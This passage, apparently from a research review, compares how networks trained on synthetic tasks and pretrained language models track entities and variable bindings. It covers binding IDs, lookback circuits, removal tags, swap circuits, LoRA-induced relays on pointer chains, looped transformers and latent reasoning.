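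The most direct evidence that training data shapes the mechanism comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026). Li and Webb trained networks from scratch to continue sequences of arbitrary words that followed rules such as ABA or ABB. To test for an abstract representation of the rule, they swapped the activations for one rule with those for the other and counted how often the answer switched. The answer switched at most 5% of the time in networks trained with 50 or 100 different words, and nearly always in those trained with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. Networks trained with few words could also develop the abstract representation if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

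In another experiment, Li and Webb varied how many words always had the same role in training. Accuracy on similar test problems stayed near perfect, but the switching rate fell from 98% when no word had a fixed role to almost zero when every word did. In the 17-line programs, any letter can stand for any digit, so memorising letters doesn't help. In real code, however, names like i and total tend to recur in the same roles.

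Even with varied data, the small networks only partly matched pretrained models. Like pretrained models, they developed attention heads that infer the rule from the example. Pretrained models use two other types of head to apply the rule to new words, but the small networks had neither and instead rotated the words' representations in the residual stream.

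## Entity tracking in pretrained language models compared with the synthetic results

Pretrained models learn from ordinary text to keep track of things, though such text seldom demands this as strictly as a synthetic task does. For example, the text "The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2, the clock is in Box 3. Box 2 contains the" should continue with "peach". The pretrained models that researchers have examined mostly mark the peach and Box 2 as a pair, then use the mark to find the peach when they need to predict it. A model could instead copy the peach to the label of its box as it reads, much as the network trained on 17-line programs copies a digit from line to line.

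### Marks for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, called these marks binding IDs. They proposed that a model simply adds the mark to its representation of each word. For a box $b$ and an object $o$ in the $k$-th pair, this gives

$$Z_{\text{box}} = f(b) + u_k, \qquad Z_{\text{object}} = g(o) + v_k,$$

where $f(b)$ and $g(o)$ represent the box and the object themselves, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ represent "member of pair $k$". To answer a question about a box, the model looks for the object whose mark belongs to the same $k$.

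Most of the tests used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and short texts that put, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second marks by averaging over 500 texts. They then added this difference to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand, which swapped the marks without changing the countries. The model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Measured against the original text, its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the marks on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

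Marks estimated from one kind of text can also work on another. With three people and three countries, marks from texts about fruit gave 80% accuracy and marks from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for marks from the task itself and 33% for guessing. Marks from short biographies, whose attributes span several tokens, gave only 47%. The interventions worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found that in one question-answering format the model used a different method, binding the attribute directly to the name.

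### From the question back to the peach

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that do this work in Llama-7B. Their texts had seven boxes and no changes of contents. They found 72 heads that by themselves matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, whereas random sets of heads scored zero. The heads form four groups, which in the example with three boxes would work as follows:

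1. At the label 2 in "the peach is in Box 2", heads gather information about that clause.
2. At the label 2 in the question, heads attend to the earlier 2 and fetch the place of the pair in the list, which is second.
3. At the last token, heads read this place from the label in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the last token use the place to attend to the word "peach" and copy it.

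To check that the middle groups of heads pass on an object's position rather than the word itself, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a text whose answer was the third object. They then copied these heads' outputs into a run on a second text, whose answer was the first object. The model answered with the second text's third object, which was not the right answer for either text. The evidence for the first step is weaker because it rests on where that step's heads attend, and patching did not reveal what they contribute.

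Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy on the box task to 82% without replacing this circuit. The same 72 heads recovered 88–89% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the heads that fine-tuning added to the circuit did the same jobs as the original ones.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern called the lookback. The model makes two copies of some reference information. It keeps one copy, the address, next to the payload, which is content it may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where attention matches it to the address and brings the payload forward. In the boxes example, the address and the pointer both stand for "second", and the payload is the word "peach".

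Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. When asked what someone believes a container holds, the model makes two lookbacks in a row. It uses the person and the container to find the drink's place in the story, and then uses that place to fetch the drink. The researchers separated these stages by patching. They gave the model a story in which beer came first and coffee, the right answer, came second. They then replaced the activation at the last token with one from another story, in which the right answer was tea and came first. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the activation carried only the place. When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea", so by then the activation carried the word itself. They report the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

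If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses this information through a further lookback at the question and answer tokens. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model leaves so much until then because the question is not yet available while it processes the story. It is therefore useful to store addresses beside content that might matter instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

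### When the place in the list is not enough

Finding an object by its place in the list works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 pairs and found two further mechanisms. In a version of their test that uses boxes, each of the three mechanisms predicts a different answer. The model reads a text in which the apple, peach, clock and watch are in Boxes 1 to 4, in that order, and is asked about Box 4. The researcher then copies in the last token's activation from another text: "The apple is in Box 2, the clock is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 3, the watch is in Box 4. Box 1 contains the".

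| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | peach |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Box 1 | apple |
| Reflexive | the word "clock" | clock |

The positional mechanism almost alone determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a 20-pair list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were objects from neighbouring pairs. The models relied more on the other two mechanisms there.

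The models used either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism, depending on word order. In "the peach is in Box 2", the model cannot attach the label 2 to the word "peach", because attention at "peach" cannot reach words that come later. It uses the reflexive mechanism instead. If the sentence were "Box 2 contains the peach", it could use the lexical mechanism.

The reflexive signal is also a pointer, rather than the answer itself already copied to the last token, and it works only if its target is in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this by copying in a signal for a word that did not occur in the text the model was reading. The model did not produce that word, but it did when they instead copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

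To predict a model's answers, they combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives pair $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The positional term $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single pair. When fitted to Gemma-2-2B, the formula matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that puts all the probability on pair $i_P$ scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all pairs as equally likely.

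This comparison understates the role of position. The formula still scored between 0.69 and 0.84 with only the bell curve term, so much of the older account's weakness comes from treating position as exact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in all nine models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### What happens when the contents change

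In the examples so far, the contents of the boxes haven't changed. Tang and colleagues asked whether models update a record of the boxes as they read instructions like "Put the watch into Box 2. Remove the peach from Box 2." before a question about Box 2. They trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

One set of probes predicted the whole state of the world, meaning which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object. In CodeLlama, their accuracy stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The two scores are not directly comparable because an eight-way choice is harder than a yes-or-no question, but the first set still recovered little of the whole state at the probed token. Llama showed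 the same pattern.

The record might instead be spread over the text, as the values are in the network trained on programs. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box label in each instruction for that box's contents so far. In CodeLlama, the probes detected 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, the probes read only the last layer. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so later tokens cannot use what an earlier token holds after the last layer. Any record the model uses would therefore have to be in a lower layer.

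Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model processes the changes one at a time at the last token. If so, probes should be able to read the queried box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. Instead, the probes read the earlier contents in about the same layers as the final ones, and less accurately. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel, unlike the networks that Li and colleagues trained on rearrangements.

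The contrast between the pretrained and synthetic models may be smaller than it looks. In the associative networks of Li and colleagues, the last position first holds the combined effect of the last two rearrangements, then of the last four. These combined effects are not earlier states of the objects, so a probe for earlier states would probably fail there too. The probe's failure in pretrained models rules out applying one change per layer, but not merging changes in pairs.

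The models also did the task poorly in the prompt format that Tang and colleagues used for the probes. When one instruction affected the queried box, CodeLlama gave the box's exact contents 5% of the time and Llama 29%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached 91%. Llama could be tracking the boxes differently when it does well.

Tang and colleagues traced the mechanism more closely for added objects. The heads that retrieve a newly added watch form four groups like those that retrieve the original peach. In CodeLlama, the two sets of heads overlap in the groups at the last token but hardly at all in the earlier groups. Both sets pass on the object's place through the same directions in the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it rarely named both objects, so it gave the full contents in only 19% of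 cases.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

After "Remove the peach from Box 2", a model has to avoid a word it would otherwise retrieve. Tang and colleagues found that the instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the peach's score least, so the peach fell in the ranking. This also happened, to a lesser degree, when the instruction concerned a box the question did not ask about.

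Probes detected that an object had been removed at two tokens in the instruction, the object's name and the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal at the name in early layers, the model included the removed object in its answer again. Erasing the signal at the box number had no such effect. The model thus seems to tag an object as removed regardless of which box it is in. This rule always works in the standard test because each object is in only one box.

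If this account is right, the model should fail when the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the named box | The peach is in Box 2. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 2 contains the | 84% | 49% |
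| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 1 and 2 each hold a peach. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 2 contains the | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 2. Put the peach into Box 1. Box 1 contains the | 62% | 1% |

The example with two peaches is the cleanest test, since an instruction to remove something that isn't there might also confuse a human reader. Erasing the tag corrected 73% of CodeLlama's errors in the two-peach texts, but only 24% in texts where the object returned, which also require the model to account for the order of the instructions.

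Llama almost never failed when the object was put back. Either it tracks the order of the instructions, or a "put" outweighs a removal tag regardless of which comes first. Reversing the two instructions would distinguish these possibilities. The suppression was also stronger when the removal involved the queried box, so a weaker mechanism that responds to the box may exist alongside the tag.

### Swaps without named objects

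Unlike instructions to put or remove something, "Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" does not name the objects involved. If Box 1 holds the apple and Box 2 the peach, a model could immediately record that Box 1 now holds the peach and Box 2 the apple. Or it could leave the original pairs unchanged and, when asked about Box 2, look up the first pair instead of the second to retrieve the apple.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found evidence for the redirected search in two Gemma and two Llama models. Information about the object went from its original mention to the last token without passing through its new box. Patching the full stop after the swap also had less effect than patching the colon just before the answer. But it had some effect on the box in question, so the models process part of the swap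 before they reach the question.

In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of 672 attention heads gave the right object 89% of the time. The full model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. One group of heads in the circuit selects which pair to read. Oh and Demberg took this group's attention pattern from a source text that required the first object and imposed it on a receiving text that required the second. The score of the receiving text's first object rose by 6.79, while the score of the source text's answer rose by only 0.26, so the heads were passing on which pair to read rather than the object itself.

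Attention compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier ones. If both carry binding IDs, changing the ID in either one should redirect attention, and changing both together should cancel out. Oh and Demberg measured how often the most-attended pair switched:

| Model | Random change | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 47% | 31% | 12% |
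| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 1% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 6% | 36% | 27% |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as expected. In the Llama models only the keys matter, so the selection must work at least partly in another way. Oh and Demberg treat this as a difference between the two families, but the larger Gemma model barely responded to any of the changes, so the evidence for a distinct Gemma pattern comes mainly from Gemma-2-9B.

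### Synthetic and pretrained models side by side

| | Variable programs | Rearrangements | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model passes on | the value, from line to line | combined rearrangements, which give the state | mostly an address, then the word it leads to |
| When it does the work | while reading each line | while reading the list, over several layers | it marks pairs while reading and does most of the rest at the question |
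| Which heuristics remain | a rule that favours the first line | parity, in some networks | a removal tag that ignores the box |
| How it fails | answers on line 1, in programs of unfamiliar length | abruptly, beyond a certain list length | neighbouring pairs in long lists; objects of the same kind as a removed one |

The models differ most in what information they move between tokens and when. The network in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* moves the value forward before it reaches the query. In a pretrained model, the object's name usually stays where it first appeared until the last token retrieves it. A researcher who expected the synthetic mechanism would look for the peach at the label of Box 2 and probably not find it there.

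Both kinds of model retain heuristics, which high scores on the standard task can hide, but the heuristics differ. Nobody could have derived the pretrained models' removal tag from the synthetic model's first-line rule, because the synthetic programs contain no instruction to remove anything.

### Does naming the objects make the difference?

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't update states step by step because the text names the objects and the instructions say which ones to move. Naming does make the task easier. In the hierarchy of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, "Put the peach into Box 2" is only an aperiodic change, since it makes "the peach is in Box 2" true whatever the box held. If there is only one peach, the last instruction that mentions it determines where it is, so the model can ignore the earlier ones. The result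 of a swap depends on what the boxes hold, so swaps lie above the aperiodic level, and swaps among five or more boxes reach the hardest level.

That explains why a model could do without updating, but not why it does. Named objects cannot be the whole reason, because Oh and Demberg's swaps name only boxes and their models still did most of the computation at the question. A program line such as q = b likewise does not name the digit that q receives, yet the network trained on programs passes the digit forward as it reads. The models handle the two tasks differently even though neither kind of instruction names what is moved, so something else must contribute.

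The swap result is limited, however, because only one swap affected the answer. (Oh and Demberg also tried texts with a second swap, but it was a distractor.) A model loses little by waiting until the question to work out a single swap. Suppose instead that an apple starts in Box 1, and the text swaps Boxes 1 and 2, then Boxes 2 and 3, and asks about Box 3. Working backwards, the model has to go from Box 3 to Box 2, then to Box 1, and then to the apple. If it did this only at the last token, each swap would take another lookup in a later layer. With many swaps it would run out of layers, so updating the contents while reading would become more useful.

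Differences in training may also explain the gap. Every synthetic example rewarded tracking, either after each rearrangement or in the question at the end of each program, while ordinary text seldom rewards it so reliably. The synthetic-task models and the pretrained models also differ in size by a factor of 50 or more. Llama-3.1-70B made fewer removal errors than CodeLlama-13B, but their training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

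### Separating data, format and scale

None of these studies varies data, format and scale independently. An experiment that did could start from pairs of stories with the same boxes, the same number of changes and the same final contents. One version would name what moves ("Move the peach from Box 2 to Box 3") and the other would not ("Move whatever is in Box 2 to Box 3"). Each answer should depend on at least two changes in a row, so that the model has something to combine.

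| Possible cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | named or unnamed objects | the model | the same model updates while reading only when objects are unnamed |
| Data | pretraining on ordinary text, or training only on the stories | design, size and story format | the pretrained model waits for the question and the other does not |
| Scale | the number of parameters | pretraining text and story format | the time at which the model does the work shifts with size |

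The networks trained only on stories should come in two versions, one that gives the contents after every change and one that gives them only at the end. Otherwise, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of how often the networks have to answer during training. The Pythia models are suitable for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same text.

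Activation patching would be a better measure than probes alone. The researcher would run the model on two stories that differ only in the first object, then copy activations from one run to the other at the tokens of each later change, layer by layer. If the model updates as it processes the story, patching the latest relevant change should be enough to alter the answer. That patch should have little effect if the model computes the answer only at the end, in which case the object's first mention should matter up to the layer where the last token retrieves it. The stories must also be easy enough for the smallest model, because a model that mostly answers wrongly may have no tracking mechanism.

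## Pretrained and looped models on pointer-chasing chains

Pretrained models are hard to compare with models trained on synthetic tasks when the two do different tasks. Jin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving pretrained models the toy task. They measured how long a chain of assignments each model can follow, then made a tiny change to some of the models and traced its effects through the rest of each network.

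### Reach

Each program mixes two or three chains of equal length and asks for the value at the end of one of them. A chain's length includes the line with the noun, so K = apple, B = K, D = B has length three. The model has to answer immediately. The main survey used three chains and counted an answer as right if the model scored the correct noun above the nouns of the other two chains. Guessing therefore gives 33%.

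A model's reach is the length at which its accuracy first falls to 80%, interpolated linearly between the lengths tested. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 83.5% on three lines and 54% on four, so its reach is 3.1 lines.

Jin and colleagues tested thirteen base models, which are pretrained but not further trained as assistants. The models were from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 292 billion parameters, had a reach of 4.0 lines but scored only 42% on six lines and 38% on eight. The 12-layer toy model trained on 17-line programs does better on a very similar task, with less than a thousandth of the parameters.

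### Where the default computation stops

The pretrained models follow part of a chain while reading the program and a little more of it at the end. Jin and colleagues trained probes to tell which chain each line belongs to. In Qwen3-8B, the probes succeeded up to the fourth line of a chain by layer 17, and none of the remaining layers added a fifth. In the other models, they stopped at the third, fourth or fifth line. The model can then follow one or two more references at the final position. If the query is about line five, for example, one step back to line four is enough. At around layer 32 of 36, the model copies the noun to the final position.

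More layers barely help, because the final position follows references for only about seven layers, whether the model has 16 layers or 64. In Qwen3-8B, about ten layers lie between this stage and the point where the model copies the noun. Blocking the final position's attention to the reference lines in those ten layers changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Qwen3-8B fails on four-line chains with plenty of layers left, which complicates a common explanation of why transformers lose track of changing states. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that each new input pushes the state into deeper layers until the model runs out of depth.

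### A small update at one layer

Jin and colleagues then trained a small addition to Qwen3-8B and kept all the original weights frozen. The addition is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of adjusting a large model cheaply. This one changes the residual stream $h$ as it enters layer 14:

$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BA\,h.$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the 4,096 numbers in $h$ to eight, $B$ expands them back to 4,096, and $s$ is a single number that stayed very close to 1. The eight intermediate numbers make this a rank-8 LoRA. It has 65,537 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model's total. It changes the vector at each token separately, so it cannot carry information from one line of the program to another.

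Training took 1,200 steps, with 16 programs per step. Each program contained two chains of up to 20 lines. A penalty discouraged the LoRA from changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. With longer training, the model answered 98% of 40-line chains correctly, and its reach rose to 50 lines.

These figures use a stricter score, in which the right noun must rank above every other token in the vocabulary. Part of the gain therefore comes from learning to answer with a noun from the program. A LoRA trained the same way at layer 26 scored 54.5%, about what a model would get by picking one of the two nouns at random. So learning the answer format probably accounts for the rise from 15.5% to about 50%, and following the chain for the rest.

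The gain was smaller under other conditions. Accuracy on 24-line chains fell to 76.5% when the lines of the two chains were randomly interleaved. With a third chain, which was absent from the LoRA's training data, accuracy on 16-line chains was 58%, compared with 8% for the frozen model. A separate LoRA, trained on short three-chain programs in code, raised accuracy on five-line chains of English sentences such as "B means the same as A" from 0% to 94%.

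Reach depends heavily on which layer has the LoRA. Moving the LoRA from layer 20 to layer 21 of Qwen3-8B cut reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2, and two other models showed similarly sharp drops.

### The relay

With the LoRA in place, information about which chain a line belongs to spreads much further down the program. Jin and colleagues call this spread a relay. In Qwen3-8B it takes place within a few middle layers, as these results for 16-line chains show:

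| After layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line the probes can read, frozen model | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Last line the probes can read, with LoRA | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Lines up the chain that attention reaches, with LoRA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The relay depends on each line attending to its parent, the line that defines the variable on its right-hand side. For example, the parent of D = B is B = K, which defines B. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention to parent lines in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of six to twelve lines fell to between 48% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they blocked it in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished, accuracy stayed at 98% or more.

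Attention to the parent seems to supply the names needed to look further up a line's chain. In a chain that includes C = B, D = C and E = D, the last line can pick up the name C from its parent, D = C, and use it to find the line that defines C. Probes on another model, Ouro, support this account. They could read names from three to six lines up the chain, even at lines the relay had not yet reached, and blocking attention to parents made these names harder to read.

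Pointer doubling reads one exact line in each round, and the distance doubles from one round to the next. In the relay, the distance usually grows by only one or two lines per layer, and a head may spread its attention over up to five earlier lines. The relay is therefore slower than doubling but faster than following one link per layer.

Like the toy model trained on 17-line programs, the relay moves information from line to line within the program. When Jin and colleagues trained and applied the LoRA only on the program's tokens, it kept its full benefit, while a LoRA on the question alone added just two to four lines. But the lines pass on which chain they belong to, while the noun stays at the top of the chain until a late layer copies it. This is closer to the addresses that entity-tracking circuits in pretrained models use to find the contents of boxes. The toy model alone would have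 led a researcher to look for the noun at every line.

### Default and accessible computation

Jin and colleagues distinguish what a model does by default from what it can compute after a specified change. Qwen3-8B follows about three lines by default, but its frozen layers can follow dozens once a LoRA has altered their input. Unlike the toy models, then, pretrained models do not follow long chains by default. But their weights can support this kind of relay and already contain much of what it requires, such as heads that attend to the parent line.

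"Accessible" always means accessible to a particular intervention, and a different one might give a longer or shorter reach. For example, adding a fixed vector to every token in Ouro raised its reach from 2.5 lines to 7.1, far less than the LoRA did. A failure to extend the chain also proves little if the researcher tried the wrong layer.

Similar gaps occur when models write out their reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that switching off a single attention head often corrected a model's wrong next-token prediction.

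Small updates also help with questions in ordinary language. Jin and colleagues trained new LoRAs on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A LoRA at layer 6 raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52.9% to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 lowered it to 51.3%. This matches the pattern for programs, where only early LoRAs help. But they did not trace a relay on these questions, so the match does not show that the model answers them the same way.

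### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times, so that

$$x^{(t)} = f_\theta\left(x^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the whole block and $T$ the number of loops. Four layers run eight times do as much sequential work as 32 separate layers, with about an eighth of the parameters. A looped model also seems well suited to pointer chains, because it could apply the same lookup in every loop.

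Two families of pretrained looped models were available for testing. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and was trained to run them four times. Huginn has a looped core of four layers, with two layers before it and two after. In pretraining, the core ran a varying number of times, 32 on average. The table gives the reach of both models in lines, before and after training a LoRA. These tests used two chains and scored only the model's choice between the chains' nouns.

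| Model | Loops | Frozen | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 8 | 2.2 | at least 160 |
| Huginn | 4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Huginn | 8 | 1.6 | 31 |
| Huginn | 16 | 1.4 | 58 |
| Huginn | 32 | 1.5 | 30 |

Without the LoRA, extra loops hardly helped. Ouro-2.6B has twice as many layers per loop as Ouro-1.4B but did about as poorly. With the LoRA, each loop continued the relay from where the previous one had stopped. On 40-line programs, the probes could read up to line 4 after Ouro's first loop, and up to lines 9, 25 and 40 after the next three. The LoRA was trained on chains of at most 40 lines, so the reach of 160 lines is four times the longest chain in its training.

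The gains reverse when a model runs for too many loops. Ouro's reach dropped to 20 lines at twelve loops. The largest figures also come from favourable conditions. The programs interleaved the two chains line by line, and a second training run reached 52 lines after four loops instead of 60.

Looping also helps a standard model. Jin and colleagues repeated layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, using a LoRA trained for this purpose. Accuracy on 64-line chains was 34% with no repetition, 66% with one and 92% with two.

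The number of remaining layers matters less than which layers they are. In Ouro-2.6B, a LoRA applied at layer 24 of the final loop had 24 layers after it but gave a reach of only 4.7 lines. The same kind of LoRA applied at layer 12, before the middle layers had finished running, gave a reach of 9.6 lines.

### Did the update teach the task?

One objection is that the LoRA taught the ability rather than revealing it. It was trained on 19,200 programs of the same kind that Jin and colleagues later used for testing, and models usually improve at tasks they train on.

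The small size of the LoRA is weak evidence against this objection. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the benefit of fine-tuning an entire model, which suggests that the abilities were largely present already. But *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) found that transformers could learn modular arithmetic, decimal addition and other tasks when only their embedding layers were trained and all other weights were random and frozen. So frozen layers can support a computation they were never trained to perform.

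The OLMo checkpoints provide better evidence. Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of LoRA, at layer 6, on OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. With the LoRA, reach was about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10.2 after 84 billion, and 23.7 after 336 billion. Without it, reach stayed below two lines at every checkpoint. If the LoRA had taught the whole task, it should have worked about equally well on every checkpoint, since the architecture and the LoRA's training were the same.

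With the LoRA, the earliest checkpoint could look up a single line 99% of the time, but it got only 58.5% on two-line chains, close to chance. Pretraining between 21 and 84 billion tokens must have added something that helps the model follow a link. It is less clear whether this was an ability to follow links or just better representations, which would make any such task easier to learn.

Model size also matters. With the best LoRA that Jin and colleagues tried, reach was 6 lines in Llama-3.2-1B, 22 in Qwen3-1.7B and at least 24 in the eight larger models they tested. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern in written reasoning. Fine-tuning on 29 examples of another model's reasoning helped a 32-billion-parameter model a great deal but gave smaller models little or no benefit.

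A LoRA that acts only in Ouro's first loop tests the objection in a different way. Jin and colleagues trained one, and although the remaining loops use only the original weights, reach rose to 9.5 lines after two loops, 21.5 after three and about 25 after four. The original layers must therefore be able to continue a relay once it has started. However, the LoRA was trained on the answer at the end of all four loops, so it could learn to prepare activations that suit the later ones. The result shows that the original layers can carry out most of the relay from a suitable starting point, but they never produce that starting point by default. It also covers only chains of up to about 25 lines, since the LoRAs that produced the results for 60 and 160 lines act in every loop.

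The evidence suggests that the LoRA taught the models to start the relay, while pretraining supplied most of the mechanism that continues it. Pretraining probably did not produce the complete relay circuit. In frozen Ouro, the heads that read several lines up the chain after LoRA training mostly attended no further than the parent line. The LoRA changed their behavior by giving them new inputs.

A measure of how much a model learns in training could make this judgement more precise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that improved accuracy does not distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. They propose to add up, over the training examples,

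$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

The first term is the model's error on example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and the second is the finished model's average error on new examples. If a few examples are enough to bring the error down, the sum stays small. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, sometimes just a few bits from a single example. The number of training programs, 19,200, doesn't show whether the LoRA elicited an ability or taught one, because the model may have learned most of what it needed from the first few hundred. Its errors during training would show how quickly it learned.

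### The same relay in models trained from scratch

Jin and colleagues also trained small looped transformers from random weights on pointer programs. Each model repeats a two-layer block two to eight times. The probes again showed a relay. In 108 of 165 layer steps, it advanced by exactly as many lines as attention reached back. It advanced by fewer lines in 49 steps and by more in 8. The middle layers of Ouro with the LoRA show the same relation between the relay's progress and attention's reach.

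Some of this agreement is expected, because information about which chain a line belongs to can hardly come from lines its attention does not reach, so any relay would rarely advance further than attention reaches. The exact matches are more informative, since a relay could easily have fallen short of that distance more often. The details vary even among the small models. Those with four to eight layers attended two or three lines up when trained on chains of up to eight lines, while those with twelve attended only to the parent and advanced one line per layer.

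*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) examined looped models more closely on a related task. It gave small transformers the links of a 16-node ring in random order and asked where a walk of up to 15 steps would end. A four-layer block run eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while a standard 32-layer transformer trained the same way never did. At a lower learning rate, the standard model succeeded in four of five runs, so looping mainly made the solution easier to find.

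The two designs solved the task differently. In the looped model, probes could read the nodes along the walk one after another, at roughly one step per loop. In the standard model, probes could read none of these nodes in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable within about five layers. When Sesodia and colleagues copied activations into the looped model from a run with a different starting node, the model usually finished that run's walk.

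The number of steps the model took along the chain in each loop depended on how many loops it had in training. A model with only four loops took several steps in each. The LoRAs in Ouro show a similar pattern. One trained to answer after a single loop covered 12.5 lines in that loop, while those trained with two and four loops covered 4.4 and 1.9 lines in their first. Because the number of steps per loop varies in both kinds of model, we cannot work out how many steps a model has taken by counting its loops.

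Earlier work found little sign of a step-by-step chain inside Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this work may have missed one because it used no trained probes, or that training Huginn with varying numbers of loops may have prevented one from forming. A simpler possibility is that there is no long chain to find on tasks like this one, since Jin and colleagues' results show that Huginn follows fewer than two lines by default.

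Looping seems to favour algorithms that work through steps in order. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) found that looped transformers tend to learn a serial solution to tasks such as lists of rearrangements, while standard ones learn to merge steps in parallel, like the associative networks in the earlier section. However, in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), small looped models that followed eight links reached the same answer through different sequences of intermediate predictions.

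### Reasoning in vectors

Latent-reasoning models also repeat their computation, but they do it by feeding the final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. This lets them take several internal steps before they write an answer.

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compared this design with four-layer models that answer directly, write out a proof first or process six meaningless pause tokens. The task was to decide which of two nodes in a network can be reached from a starting node. All the models trained on problems of three to six hops, and most did well within that range. On problems of seven to twelve hops, the two latent-reasoning models did best, and the model that wrote out proofs did worst.

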